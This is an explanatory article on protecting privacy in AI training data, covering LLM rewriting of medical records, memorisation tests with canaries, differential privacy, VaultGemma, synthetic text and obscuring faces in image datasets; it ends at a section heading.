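| Town | Bedford | Bedford | Lowell |
| Conditions | Hypertension, dental caries | Hypertension, dental caries | Hypertension, dental caries |
| Medicines | Lisinopril, sodium fluoride, Mabsartinib | Lisinopril, sodium fluoride, Mabsartinib | Lisinopril, sodium fluoride, imatinib |

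The plain rewriter only turned a list into sentences. It kept "Mabsartinib" because a prescription is a medical fact, and it kept the name and address because it had no instruction to remove them. Paraphrasing leaves drug names and phone numbers in the text because they have no synonyms.

The privacy-aware rewriter removed the secret but lost some accuracy. Imatinib is a leukaemia drug, and nothing else in the record suggests leukaemia. In a longer example, the rewriting model GPT-5.5 replaced a history of bypass surgery with a different heart procedure. Qwen3.5-4B, a much smaller rewriter, turned a normal pregnancy into an ectopic one. GPT-5.5 also replaced a social security number starting with 999, a prefix the US government never issues, with one that could belong to a real person.

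### The comparison on medical records

To measure how much each method reduces leakage, Zhao and colleagues generated 5,000 patient records with the program Synthea. Because the records were new, the models could not have seen them in pretraining. The team then made 100 canaries, each combining the medical details of one of these records with a new identity and a coined drug name. They split the canaries into five groups of 20 and included each canary 1, 4, 16, 32 or 64 times, depending on its group. This added 2,340 records, bringing the total to 7,340.

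They fine-tuned two open models, Qwen3.5-4B-Base and gpt-oss-20b, with two passes over the data. They repeated this for each of six methods:

- direct training on the original records;
- masking with OpenAI's Privacy Filter;
- plain rewriting;
- privacy-aware rewriting;
- the Goldfish objective, which leaves some tokens out of the training target;
- differentially private training, which limits each record's effect on the weights and adds noise.

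#### How Goldfish works

Ordinary training adjusts a model to predict every token in a document. *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs* (2024) introduces an objective that skips some tokens when calculating the loss. The model still receives those tokens as context, but it is not trained to predict them. If it later starts to reproduce the document, it has to guess each skipped token, and a wrong guess can make the rest of its output diverge from the original. The developers of Apertus used this objective in pretraining.

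Zhao and colleagues skipped about one token in four. Their rule chooses tokens based on the surrounding text, so it skips the same ones in all 64 copies of a canary. If the tokens were chosen at random, the model would almost certainly train on every token in at least one copy.

Goldfish is better suited to long passages than to short secrets. If a drug name has four tokens and training skips each one independently with a probability of 25%, the chance that it skips none and the model learns the whole name is 32%.

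#### Leakage

To test for leakage, the team gave each model the original record up to the planted drug name and ranked that name against 6,300 other coined names. The highest possible canary exposure score was 12.6, and random ranking would give an average of about 1.4. The table shows the average score and, in brackets, the share of canaries whose planted name ranked first.

| Method | Qwen3.5-4B-Base | gpt-oss-20b |
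|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.49 (0%) | 1.39 (0%) |
| Direct training | 12.22 (86%) | 10.98 (73%) |
| Masking | 12.16 (87%) | 10.76 (68%) |
| Goldfish | 10.38 (53%) | 8.90 (37%) |
| Plain rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 7.85 (30%) | 4.91 (7%) |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by Qwen3.5-4B | 6.94 (24%) | 4.03 (6%) |
| Plain rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 6.86 (12%) | 4.46 (4%) |
| Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 | 2.21 (5%) | 1.71 (1%) |
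| Differentially private training | 1.74 (0%) | 1.56 (0%) |

Masking leaked about as much as direct training. After direct training, the Qwen model had a 16% chance of producing a drug name it had seen in one record and a 99% chance of producing one it had seen in 64 records. After masking, the chances were 7% and 94%. With Goldfish, the chance levelled off at 30% to 40%, which would be consistent with about a third of the names escaping the skipping rule. The larger gpt-oss-20b memorised single records much less readily. After direct training, it produced a name that appeared in one record about once in 37,000 attempts, but it produced a name that appeared in 64 records 69% of the time.

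Plain rewriting lowered the scores considerably, even though the rewriters kept the drug name in the published examples. One likely reason is that the test prompt reproduced the original record's layout, while the model had learned the name in a different layout. An attacker who worded the prompt differently might do better. The team also asked the model questions, such as which medicine beginning with M a named patient took. The two tests ranked the methods similarly overall, but their rankings agreed poorly for the methods that leaked most.

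With privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5, average scores came close to those of a model that had never seen the records, but the rewriting failed in a few cases. Among the 20 canaries with 16 copies, the Qwen model produced one drug name 0.5% of the time, while the next most likely had a chance of about 1 in 100 billion. GPT-5.5 rewrote each copy separately, so secrets in repeated records had more chances to remain. If a rewriter has a 1% chance of failing to remove a secret from any one copy, the secret will remain in at least one of 64 copies 47% of the time. Deduplicating before rewriting would reduce this risk.

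The instruction helped much less when the small Qwen model did the rewriting. Later versions of GPT-5 protected privacy better than earlier ones. Letting the rewriter reason before answering generally helped, but adding more reasoning did not bring consistent gains, nor did summarising each record and then expanding the summary. Training once on each of five different rewrites was no better than training five times on one rewrite, which needed only a fifth as much rewriting.

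#### Capability

The researchers measured capability by how well each fine-tuned model predicted complete, unseen records and the last medicine in a record. Direct training did best, and differentially private training did worse than most other methods. Privacy-aware rewriting by GPT-5.5 came close to direct training while leaking far less, so Zhao and colleagues conclude that it offers the best balance. A hospital that cared mainly about leakage could reasonably prefer differentially private training.

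Privacy-aware rewriting generally produced more capable models than plain rewriting, which is surprising because it falsifies some of the facts. The difference may come from layout. In the long published example, the privacy-aware rewriters kept the layout of the original record, which the test records shared, while the plain rewriters changed it. Models also score better on the capability tests by predicting what a typical record looks like, so an ectopic pregnancy invented by a rewriter would barely affect the scores, though it would matter a great deal to a doctor using the model.

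#### Using a model as a judge

Fine-tuning a model to test every set of rewrites takes a lot of compute, so the team checked whether another model could predict the results by reading the data. GPT-5.6 Sol compared originals with their rewrites and scored each rewrite for privacy and quality. The team measured how closely its rankings matched the test results using Spearman's ρ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

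The judge's privacy ranking matched the leakage test well (ρ = 0.89 for the Qwen model), but the rewrites it ranked higher for quality tended to produce less capable models (ρ = −0.64). A curator could use a judge to discard leaky rewriting methods early, but would still have to train a model to find out which rewrites were useful. The judge assessed only rewriters from the GPT series and may do worse on others.

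#### How far the results apply

The choice of secret put masking at a disadvantage because Privacy Filter has no category for medicines. In the published example, the filter replaced the patient's name, address and social security number but missed the date of birth. Masking would probably have done much better if the canaries had been phone numbers. The experiment therefore provides little evidence of how well masking protects the identifiers the filter was built to find.

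The same choice probably helped privacy-aware rewriting. A drug name that exists nowhere else is the kind of rare detail the rewriter is instructed to replace. Marta's swim is harder to disguise because "reservoir" and "June" are ordinary words, and a rewriter would need information that only one 42-year-old accountant took part. Krčo and colleagues' tests showed how much rewriting depends on the model identifying which details to hide.

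The study also covers only fine-tuning, on a small dataset in which nearly a third of the records were copies of canaries. In pretraining, a record would be one of billions and would probably affect the model less. No one has yet run the same comparison on a model pretrained from scratch, so the ranking of the methods may not apply to pretraining.

### Rewriting at larger scale

*Generative Data Refinement* (Jiang, Araújo and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewriting records so that developers can train on material they would otherwise discard. The method, from Google DeepMind, uses a language model to remove the personal data from each record while changing as little as possible. The researchers compared it with a commercial detection service that uses patterns and small classifiers.

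Their main test used more than 20,000 sentences containing 108 kinds of identifier, such as Canadian driving licence numbers. For each all-digit identifier, they also wrote a sentence that used the same digits harmlessly, for instance as a scientific measurement.

| | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting with Gemini Pro 1.5 | 99% | 80% |
| Commercial detection service | 53% | 52% |

The rewriter missed almost no identifiers, but it also changed harmless numbers. The numeric test had one harmless sentence for every real identifier, so 80% precision means it changed roughly a quarter of the harmless numbers. Precision would be much lower on the web, where harmless numbers are far more common than identifiers. Gemini Pro 1.5 also wrote the test sentences, which may have made them easier for it to interpret than real web text.

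Jiang and colleagues then tested whether a model trained on rewritten data leaks less. They generated descriptions of 10,000 invented companies, treating the current chief executive's name as public and the incoming chief's name as private. They fine-tuned small models on three versions of the data and asked the models for the names.

| Training data | Public facts answered correctly | Private facts answered correctly |
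|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Masked by the detection service | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten | 25% | 0% |

The detection service removed every name it found, so the model trained on the resulting text learned nothing useful. Rewriting kept most of the public facts, and none of the private ones leaked in the test. This is a rare experiment that checks both the data and a model trained on it. However, each description listed the incoming chief executive in a separate labelled field, which made the private fact much easier to recognise than it would be on an ordinary web page.

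The largest test covered 1.2 million lines of code from 479 open-source projects. Experts had marked the lines containing personal data, and the rewriter agreed with them on most lines. The detection service often failed to find the right line and flagged many projects that the experts considered clean, so a curator who dropped every flagged project would lose a lot of good code. When the rewriter raised a false alarm, it mostly replaced one harmless placeholder with another, but it occasionally replaced a variable name, which can break a program.

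Computing power is the main obstacle to rewriting a whole web crawl. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a dataset could take up to about a third of the computing needed to train a model on it, though developers could reuse the result for later models. Smaller rewriters need less computing. Without extra training, they had similar recall to Gemini Pro 1.5 but much lower precision. After fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, Flash 8B did better than Gemini Pro 1.5 on both measures. Those examples resembled the test sentences, so its advantage might shrink on other text.

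The method also handles each document separately, so it does not address personal data that a reader can infer by combining documents. Jiang and colleagues leave that problem for future work.

### Differential privacy

A rewriter may miss a secret, and a test may fail to reveal the miss. Differential privacy gives a guarantee that holds whatever the attacker tries. It compares what an algorithm would do with a dataset D and with a neighbouring dataset D′, which differs from D by a single record. In this setting, the algorithm M is usually the training process, and its output is the finished model. Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide to generating private synthetic data, give the standard definition. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets and every set S of possible outputs,

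P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Suppose D includes Marta's record and D′ doesn't, and S is the set of all models that would reveal her illness when someone asks. Leaving δ aside, training is at most e^ε times as likely to produce such a model with her record as without it. The same limit applies to any increase in likelihood from leaving her record out.

A smaller ε gives stronger protection. The table, which again ignores δ, shows what different values mean for an attacker who starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that Marta's record was in the training data.

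| ε | Largest increase in any outcome's probability | Attacker's greatest possible certainty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% |

Ponomareva and colleagues describe ε values below 1 as strong and those below 10 as reasonable. The other parameter, δ, allows a small probability that the limit set by ε fails. It has to be tiny, because with δ = 0.001 an algorithm could have a one-in-a-thousand chance of publishing each person's record in full and still satisfy the definition. Developers usually set δ below one divided by the number of records.

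The guarantee doesn't stop a model from learning general patterns that also apply to Marta. If thousands of other records show that people often return to sport after chemotherapy, the model can learn this with or without her record.

#### Clipping and noise

The usual algorithm for training a model with this guarantee is DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each example produces a gradient, a list of the changes to the weights that would make the model predict that example better. The program averages the gradients from a batch of examples and adjusts the weights accordingly. An unusual record can produce a very large gradient and so have an outsized effect on the weights.

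DP-SGD first clips the gradients, shrinking any that are longer than a limit C to length C. With a limit of 1, for example, a gradient of length 5 from Marta's résumé would shrink to a fifth of its size. DP-SGD then sums the clipped gradients, adds random noise in proportion to C, and divides by the batch size. The noise makes it hard to tell whether any one gradient was part of the sum.

Every training step reveals a little more about the training data, so the developer has to calculate the total privacy loss over the run. Large batches help because the useful signal grows with batch size while the noise stays the same. Computing and clipping a separate gradient for each example makes training slower and more expensive.

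#### What counts as one record

The definition protects "one record", and the developer decides what that means. On web data the choice matters at least as much as ε.

If a record is a fixed-length sequence of tokens, the guarantee limits the effect of each sequence, but a long document may fill many sequences. If a record is a document, the guarantee covers Marta's résumé but not the copy on a recruitment site, which counts as another document. The guarantee covers Marta herself only if a record includes everything about one person.

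Protection for one record extends to several but weakens quickly. With ε = 2 per record, the limit for two records is ε = 4, which allows a 55-fold increase in probability. For seven records it is ε = 14, which allows a more than million-fold increase. If a secret appears in hundreds of records, the formal limit is meaningless. Jiang and colleagues make this objection to differential privacy, citing a company secret that many employees mention in their emails as an example.

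To promise protection for each person, a developer would need to identify everyone each document is about. Ponomareva and colleagues say this is essentially never possible in practice. A company can come close with its own data by grouping records by user account. This doesn't work for a web crawl, which has no user accounts and may include pages about the same person written by their employer, a newspaper and strangers.

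The medical records experiment shows that actual leakage can be far below the formal limit. Zhao and colleagues used ε = 8 and treated every copy of a canary as a separate record, so the limit for a canary with 64 copies would be ε = 512, which is too high to rule out any leakage. Even so, the chance that either model produced a planted drug name stayed below 1 in 100 billion at every number of copies, as it did without fine-tuning. This is encouraging evidence about one kind of attack, but the mathematics does not guarantee such low leakage for repeated records.

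#### VaultGemma

Most research on differential privacy in language models covers fine-tuning, which does not affect what a model has already memorised in pretraining. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model trained with differential privacy from the start of pretraining. The model has 1 billion parameters and was, at its release, the largest such model with publicly available weights. Google trained it on the same 13-trillion-token dataset as an earlier model, Gemma 2, after filtering out some personal data. Each training step used about 518,000 sequences.

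The guarantee is ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Before training, the developers packed short documents together and split long ones. They also sampled some documents up to seven times, and repeated sequences count as separate records under the guarantee. The guarantee for a page sampled seven times could therefore be as weak as ε = 14, even if the page appeared only once on the web.

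The developers tested for memorisation by giving the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and comparing its next 50 with the original text. They found no exact or near matches, whereas every earlier Gemma model without differential privacy had memorised a detectable amount. With a sample of this size, the true rate for this test is probably below about 3 in a million. The test did not cover short details such as phone numbers, or facts the model could express in other words.

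The privacy came at a large cost in capability:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B (2019) |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Completing everyday descriptions (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Gemma 3 also benefited from a newer training recipe, so not all of the gap is due to differential privacy. But the especially large loss in general knowledge is to be expected, because the training algorithm handles an obscure fact about a river the same way it handles Marta's phone number. If either appears in only a few sequences, clipping and noise make it hard to learn.

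Later work found a similar weakness in longer answers. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports average factual accuracy scores on science topics of 39.5% for VaultGemma, 50.4% for Gemma 3 1B and 39.1% for GPT-2. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, Gemma 3 1B 51.9% and GPT-2 27.7%. Such errors can create a different privacy problem if the model makes up facts about real people.

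### Generating new records

A developer can also train a generator on a private collection, then publish or train on the text it writes. For example, a clinic might fine-tune a language model on its patient letters and have it write 10,000 new ones. Ponomareva and colleagues point out that, unlike releasing the fine-tuned model itself, this lets the clinic check the new letters before anyone else sees them and delete the generator so attackers can't query it. But synthetic text is not automatically private, because the generator may have memorised parts of the originals.

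#### Traces in synthetic text

Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, measured how much synthetic text reveals about the originals. They fine-tuned a model on movie reviews or news articles with planted canaries, then used it to generate a synthetic dataset of the same size. The attacker saw only the synthetic text and tried to determine which canaries had been in the training data.

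The best attack counted pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and used the counts to estimate how probable each canary was. It then compared the result with the same estimate for reference datasets whose contents were known. Its AUC was 0.71 for the movie reviews and 0.66 for the news articles.

Access to the model made membership much easier to detect. With only the synthetic text, a canary had to appear 8 to 16 times as often in the training data to be equally vulnerable. The synthetic text rarely repeated even four consecutive words of a canary. The attack relied on slight changes in word frequencies, so it could suggest that Marta's letter was in the collection without recovering any of the letter's sentences.

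Ordinary canaries can make synthetic text look safer than it is. A model easily memorises a string of random words but is unlikely to produce it when asked for a movie review. As the canaries became stranger, attacks on the model improved while attacks on the synthetic text fell towards chance. Meeus and colleagues therefore designed canaries that began like a normal review and ended with unusual text, which raised the AUC for the movie reviews to 0.76. Real records often combine routine wording with later details specific to one person in the same way.

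These results come from a demanding test, in which the canaries appeared 12 or 16 times and the attacker knew their full text and had four reference models. A letter that appeared once would be much harder to detect.

A simpler check is to search the synthetic text for real people's details, but many of the matches will be coincidences. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) keep some real records out of the generator's training data as a control. If the synthetic text contains a phone number that belongs only to someone in this control group, the generator cannot have learned it from that person's record. Such coincidences made up more than 35% of the apparent leaks, including 271 of 763 in a finance dataset. This check requires no canaries or reference models, so a clinic could run it before each release.

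#### Synthetic text with a guarantee

If a generator is differentially private, all text sampled from it has the same privacy guarantee, however much the developer samples. One-to-one rewriting can't easily offer this, because each output depends on a single person's record, and changing that person's post would visibly change its substitute. To be differentially private, a rewriter would have to add so much randomness that little of each post would survive.

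Ponomareva and colleagues describe three main ways to generate private text:

- **Private fine-tuning.** The developer fine-tunes a generator with DP-SGD. This gives the best quality, but usually needs tens of thousands of records.
- **Private inference.** An existing model reads different private records in parallel prompts, and a program combines its predictions for the next token with added randomness. The privacy cost grows with every token.
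- **Private evolution.** A model writes candidate texts without seeing any private data. Each private record votes for the candidate closest to it in meaning, and the program adds noise to the vote counts. The model then writes variations on the winners, and the process repeats.

Private evolution suits small collections and models that developers can reach only through a company's online service. However, it can work poorly when the private texts are unlike anything the model would write by itself.

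The quality of private synthetic text is still poor in specialised fields. *SynBench* (Sun, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) compared four generators on nine medical, financial and legal datasets. In one task, a classifier labelling sentences from cancer research scored 71.7 after training on real sentences and 48.2 after training on synthetic ones from a generator fine-tuned without privacy protection. When the generator used DP-SGD with ε = 4, the score fell to 11.6, barely above the 9.1 for always choosing the most common label. No generator was best on every dataset.

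A newer method may narrow the gap. *Guided Diffusion for Trustworthy Synthetic Text Generation* (2026) applies the privacy protection to numerical summaries of what the private texts mean, then steers a model to write new text with similar meanings. The method produced more useful text than private evolution and private fine-tuning on two datasets, and ran much faster than private evolution. Two datasets are too few to show that it would also work on the specialised text in Sun and colleagues' benchmark.

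The guarantee also covers only the private collection, not the underlying model's pretraining data, and better generators will not change that. Sun and colleagues ran membership inference attacks on the synthetic text and found that some did better than the stated ε should allow. They suggest that some of the supposedly private records were already in the pretraining data. Datasets that overlapped more with the pretraining data produced better synthetic text and were also easier to attack. A clinic's letters may never have been online, but a support forum's posts usually have been. A generator could therefore reveal Marta's illness from the copy of the posts in its pretraining data, even if the guarantee for the forum's own dataset still held.

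## Detecting and obscuring faces in images

Methods for cleaning text don't change Marta Lind's portrait. To keep the picture but hide who is in it, a curator has to find the face with a detector and then obscure it. The detector can miss the face, and someone may be able to recover a blurred face.

### Finding the faces

In *DATACOMP*, Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023) describe building CommonPool for a contest in selecting image-text training data. They located faces with SCRFD, a freely available detector, and compared it with Amazon's Rekognition on 3,293 random images from the pool. A detector got credit for an image only if it found every clearly visible face, and cartoon faces did not count.

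| | SCRFD | Rekognition |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 75.87% | 86.09% |
| Recall | 90.53% | 93.75% |

These percentages imply that 528 of the images showed a face. SCRFD missed 50 of them and Rekognition missed 33. SCRFD also flagged 152 images with no real face, compared with 80 for Rekognition. Gadre and colleagues consider recall more important, because blurring a few extra regions does not harm privacy. They still chose SCRFD, which had the lower recall, and Hong and colleagues suggest they did so because of speed and cost.

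If SCRFD misses a clearly visible face in 50 of every 3,293 images, it missed at least one in about 190 million CommonPool images. The audit's estimate of at least 100 million is lower partly because it excludes images in which SCRFD found some of the faces. To save computation, the curators shrank each image to 224 by 224 pixels before running the detector. This would reduce a face 20 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image to about 9 pixels, which probably explains some of the misses.

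Detectors may also work better for some groups of people than for others. Gadre and colleagues ran SCRFD on FairFace, a set of face photos labelled by demographic group, and it found the central face in every photo. A face in the middle of a picture is easier to detect, so this is weak evidence about faces in a crowd. *FairDeFace* (2025), a comparison of obscuring methods, reports that some methods failed to process many photos, especially of Asian women and Black men, and links this to bias in face detection.

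#### Adding human checks

People can correct a detector's mistakes if the dataset is small enough. Yang, Yau and colleagues did this for 1.43 million photos in ImageNet, a dataset that researchers use to train and test image classifiers (*A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, 2021). Only 3 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories are types of person, but 17% of the images contain a face, because people also appear in photos of dogs, chairs and beer bottles.

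The team ran Rekognition on every image and paid workers to adjust its boxes and add any missing ones. They then checked 1,000 images from 20 categories chosen to be difficult. The workers had reduced missed faces from 43 to 19 and false detections from 110 to 25. Many of the false detections were gorillas and dogs. CommonPool is about 9,000 times as large as ImageNet, so correcting its face detections by hand is not practical.

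#### Dropping images with faces

A curator can also discard every image that seems to contain a face. In *Multimodal C4*, Zhu, Hessel and colleagues (2023) offer a version of their dataset filtered this way. The dataset adds images to the web pages in C4. They ran an accurate detector, RetinaFace, on 60,000 images. It was too slow for all 571 million, so they trained a much faster classifier to predict whether RetinaFace would find a face. They set the classifier to catch 95% of the images that RetinaFace flagged. That figure does not account for faces that RetinaFace misses.

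The filter left 375 million images. Zhu and colleagues checked 912 of them by hand and found that 23 (2.5%) still arguably showed a mostly unobscured face. In a separate sample from the unfiltered dataset, 28.3% of images had a recognisable face. In 12 of the 23 images, the face was tiny or blurred by motion, and another image was a painting of Marilyn Monroe. Six showed someone a viewer could plausibly identify, including two models in advertisements and a passer-by in a city photo. At a rate of six in 912, the filtered dataset would contain about 2.5 million such images, but with so few cases the true number could easily be half or double that.

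Dropping an image removes the face along with the clothes, street and documents around it. However, Zhu and colleagues lost a third of their images this way, and a model trained on the rest would have few images of people to learn from.

#### Publishing the coordinates

CommonPool's download tool uses the face coordinates in the dataset's table to blur faces, but Hong and colleagues point out that users can also extract the faces with them. A user who switches off the blurring and crops each picture at the listed position gets a collection of captioned faces. SCRFD flagged about a fifth of the images in the curators' test and a quarter of those in the audit, so the table is in effect an index of 2.4 to 3.2 billion pictures, most of them showing people.

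The table also includes a numerical summary of each image. The curators produced the summaries at the same stage as the coordinates, so they apparently used the unblurred images. Blurring the downloaded copy of an image would not remove information about the face from the summary.

CommonPool's curators could have avoided publishing coordinates by distributing blurred images, but they would then have had to host billions of other people's photos. Zhu and colleagues discarded the coordinates that RetinaFace produced. But they published both the full and filtered datasets, so anyone can still compare the two and list the images that the filter removed.

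### Four ways to obscure a face

Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Blur*, a study from Meta, compare four methods of obscuring a face once a detector has found it. Let X be the image, and let M be a grid of the same size with a 1 for every pixel in the face region and a 0 everywhere else. All four methods produce

X ⊙ (1 − M) + R ⊙ M

where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The first term keeps everything outside the face, and the second fills the face region with a replacement, R.

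| Method | Replacement R | What remains of the face |
|---|---|---|
| Blacking out | 0 | Its position and size |
| Gaussian blur | X ∗ G | At each pixel, a weighted average of the pixels around it |
| Pixelation | X averaged over m × n blocks | One average colour per block |
| Pixelation with noise (DP-Pix) | The same averages plus random noise | Slightly wrong average colours |

G is a small grid of weights, largest in the centre. A wider grid gives a smoother result. In pixelation, fewer blocks mean less detail. A 100 × 100 pixel colour photo of a face contains 30,000 numbers, and pixelating it into 16 blocks (4 × 4) reduces these to 48. Using one block (1 × 1) turns the whole face a single colour.

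A row of four pixels illustrates the difference between blur and pixelation. Suppose their brightness values are 40, 80, 120 and 60. A simple blur might give each pixel half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbour's, using an edge pixel's own value in place of its missing neighbour's. The row becomes 50, 80, 95 and 75. Anyone who knows the weights can recover the original values by solving four equations with four unknowns. If the curator instead pixelates the row by averaging it into one block, every pixel becomes 75. Many other rows have the same average, so nobody can work out the original values from the result.

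Mahloujifar and colleagues make the same point about telling two people apart. D measures how different the possible pictures of one person's face are from those of another's, and is 0 if nobody could tell the two sets apart. Blacking out the faces reduces D to 0. An exact Gaussian blur leaves D unchanged, because each original has its own blurred version. Pixelation can reduce D but never increase it. It usually helps with faces, though an all-black picture and an all-white one would still look different afterwards. Adding noise limits D further, and doubling the noise level cuts that limit to a quarter.

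### Reversing a blur

To save time, image libraries approximate a Gaussian blur and round the results, which destroys some information. Mahloujifar and colleagues tested whether enough remains to recover the original.

Their attacker has a blurred image y and knows the blurring procedure G. The attacker looks for the picture that would produce y:

x* = argmin ‖y − G(x)‖

The program starts with random noise. It then blurs the image, measures how far the result is from y and adjusts the pixels of the unblurred image to reduce the difference, repeating these steps 5,000 times. The popular library PIL blurs in three passes along the rows and three down the columns, rounding after each pass. The researchers rewrote its code so that the program could calculate which way to adjust each pixel despite the rounding.

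The same search does not reverse pixelation because a vast number of images are perfect solutions. One of them is the pixelated image itself, since pixelating it again changes nothing.

The study includes examples of reconstructed faces but no scores for recognising people, because the researchers considered such a test unethical. They measured the attack's success on digits and number plates instead. The table shows the share of characters that a text-recognition program read correctly before and after the attack.

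| Method | House numbers, before | House numbers, after | Number plates, before | Number plates, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 56.8% | 84.2% | 35% | 88% |
| Heavier blur | 29.6% | 55.4% | 26% | 60% |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 | 25.9% | 25.9% | 24.6% | 24.6% |
| Pixelation, 1 × 1 | 19.6% | 19.6% | 22% | 22% |

The reading program still gets 22% of plate characters right when the plate is a single colour, perhaps because it learned the fixed format of European plates. If errors are independent, an attacker with 88% accuracy per character would read a whole seven-character plate correctly 41% of the time. With 60% accuracy, that falls to 3%.

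The lighter blur on the house numbers is as strong, relative to the blurred area, as the blur Yang and colleagues used for ImageNet. CommonPool's download tool also follows their procedure.

#### Recognition without reconstruction

An attacker may not need to restore a picture to identify what it shows. Mahloujifar and colleagues also trained a classifier on labeled images of obscured digits and used it to classify new ones.

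| Method | Handwritten digits | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Lighter blur | 97.6% | 84% |
| Heavier blur | 95.8% | 72% |
| Pixelation, 4 × 4 | 83.5% | 55.1% |
| Pixelation with noise, 4 × 4 | 80.9% | 49.2% |
| Pixelation, 2 × 2 | 51.2% | 23.8% |
| Pixelation, 1 × 1 | 22.1% | 19.6% |

Pixelation into 4 × 4 blocks withstood the reversal attack but failed here, and adding a small amount of noise made little difference. Only the coarser settings protected the house numbers well. Deciding which of ten colleagues appears in a photo is similar to reading a digit, so 4 × 4 pixelation may not protect Marta from someone who already suspects it is her. Picking her out from millions of strangers would be much harder.

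#### How realistic the attacker is

The reversal attack assumes that the attacker knows the blurring program, its settings, exactly which region was blurred, and how the program blended that region into the rest of the image. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe this as a worst case, but it is fairly realistic for web datasets because curators often publish their code. CommonPool's curators also published the coordinates of the blurred regions.

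It is easier, though, for a CommonPool user to switch off the blurring and download the original. Reversing the blur becomes useful once the original has gone offline, or when a curator distributes only blurred files. In those cases the attacker may have to work from a compressed or resized copy, which contains less information than the files in the experiment. The study covers the rounding inside the blurring program but not later compression.

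Other evidence suggests the problem extends to faces. *Fantômas* (Todt, Hanisch and Strufe, 2022) reports at least partly reversing 11 of 15 methods for anonymising face images. *Towards Context-Aware Image Anonymization with Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Aufschläger, Folz and colleagues, 2026) cites a study that retrieved the right identity for 95.9% of blurred celebrity portraits, though these were 256 pixels on each side, far larger than most faces in web photos. These results make blurring hard to defend as the default, unless the alternatives damage the trained model much more.

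### What obscuring faces costs a model

Obscuring faces has little effect on models that classify images. Yang and colleagues trained 15 types of classifier on ImageNet, three times each. Average accuracy was 70.0% with the original images, 69.4% with blurred faces and 69.1% with grey patches over the faces. They trained and tested each model on images with the same treatment.

The losses were concentrated in objects that people hold or wear near their faces. Yang and colleagues also measured how often the right answer was among a model's five best guesses. Blurring faces lowered this rate by 8.9 percentage points for harmonicas and 8.7 for masks. The drop was 0.3 points in categories where the blur covered less than 1% of the image on average, and 4 points where it covered at least 8%.

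Models trained on obscured images adapted to new tasks about as well as models trained on unobscured ones, and they detected people just as well. Results for recognising facial attributes such as a smile or glasses varied between models, with no consistent loss.

Mahloujifar and colleagues compared all four methods on a wider range of tasks. Their most relevant test for foundation models used MetaCLIP, an image-text model they trained from scratch on 2.1 billion captioned images. The first two columns show accuracy on ImageNet in per cent, and the last two show precision scores out of 100.

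| Method | Image classifier | MetaCLIP | Outlining objects | Estimating poses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.85 | 64.83 | 35.2 | 63.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 74.98 | 64.35 | 34.5 | 61.7 |
| Pixelation, 1 × 1 | 75.36 | 64.83 | 34.6 | 61.2 |
| Pixelation with noise, 4 × 4 | 75.33 | 64.67 | 34.6 | 61.4 |
| Blacking out | 75.09 | 64.38 | 34.4 | 61.0 |

In this table, Gaussian blur did best only on pose estimation, and pixelation did slightly better on the other three tasks, yet the researchers conclude that Gaussian blur preserves the most utility. Differences this small could be due to chance, and the study gives no margins of error. Blurring faces also raised MetaCLIP's accuracy on traffic signs by 3.5 points, for no obvious reason.

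Pose estimation scores fell more, by 1.8 to 2.5 points, because the model has to match parts of the image to parts of the body, but blacking out the face was still less than a point worse than blurring it. For most training purposes, a curator could therefore replace each face with a single colour instead of blurring it, with almost no further loss in performance.

Gadre and colleagues ran a similar comparison with image-text models trained on filtered CommonPool data. Blurring faces lowered ImageNet accuracy from 28.7% to 28.2% with one filter and from 20.9% to 19.6% with another. The average across all test tasks fell by 0.3 points in both cases. They warn that blurring may do more harm to models that generate images, especially those that need to produce faces.

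#### Image generation

Berrada, Verbeek and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Pre-trained Image Backbones for Semantic Image Synthesis*, measured this effect on OASIS, a model that turns a labelled layout into a realistic picture. They trained it on images with blurred faces and compared its scores with published ones for OASIS trained on the original images. FID measures how much the generated pictures, as a group, differ from real ones, so lower is better. The layout score measures how well the objects in the pictures match the requested layout, so higher is better.

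| Dataset | FID, original | FID, blurred | Layout score, original | Layout score, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO-Stuff (everyday scenes) | 17.0 | 18.8 | 52.1 | 47.1 |
| ADE-20K (varied scenes) | 28.3 | 29.1 | 53.5 | 49.6 |
| Cityscapes (streets) | 47.7 | 48.0 | 72.0 | 71.6 |

Losses of four or five points in the layout score are much larger than those for classification. Street scenes were affected least, probably because the faces in them are small. The FID scores may understate the damage because Berrada and colleagues compared the generated pictures with blurred real ones. A model that drew blurred faces would therefore not score worse, even though the blur would be obvious in a portrait.

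### What a model still learns about faces

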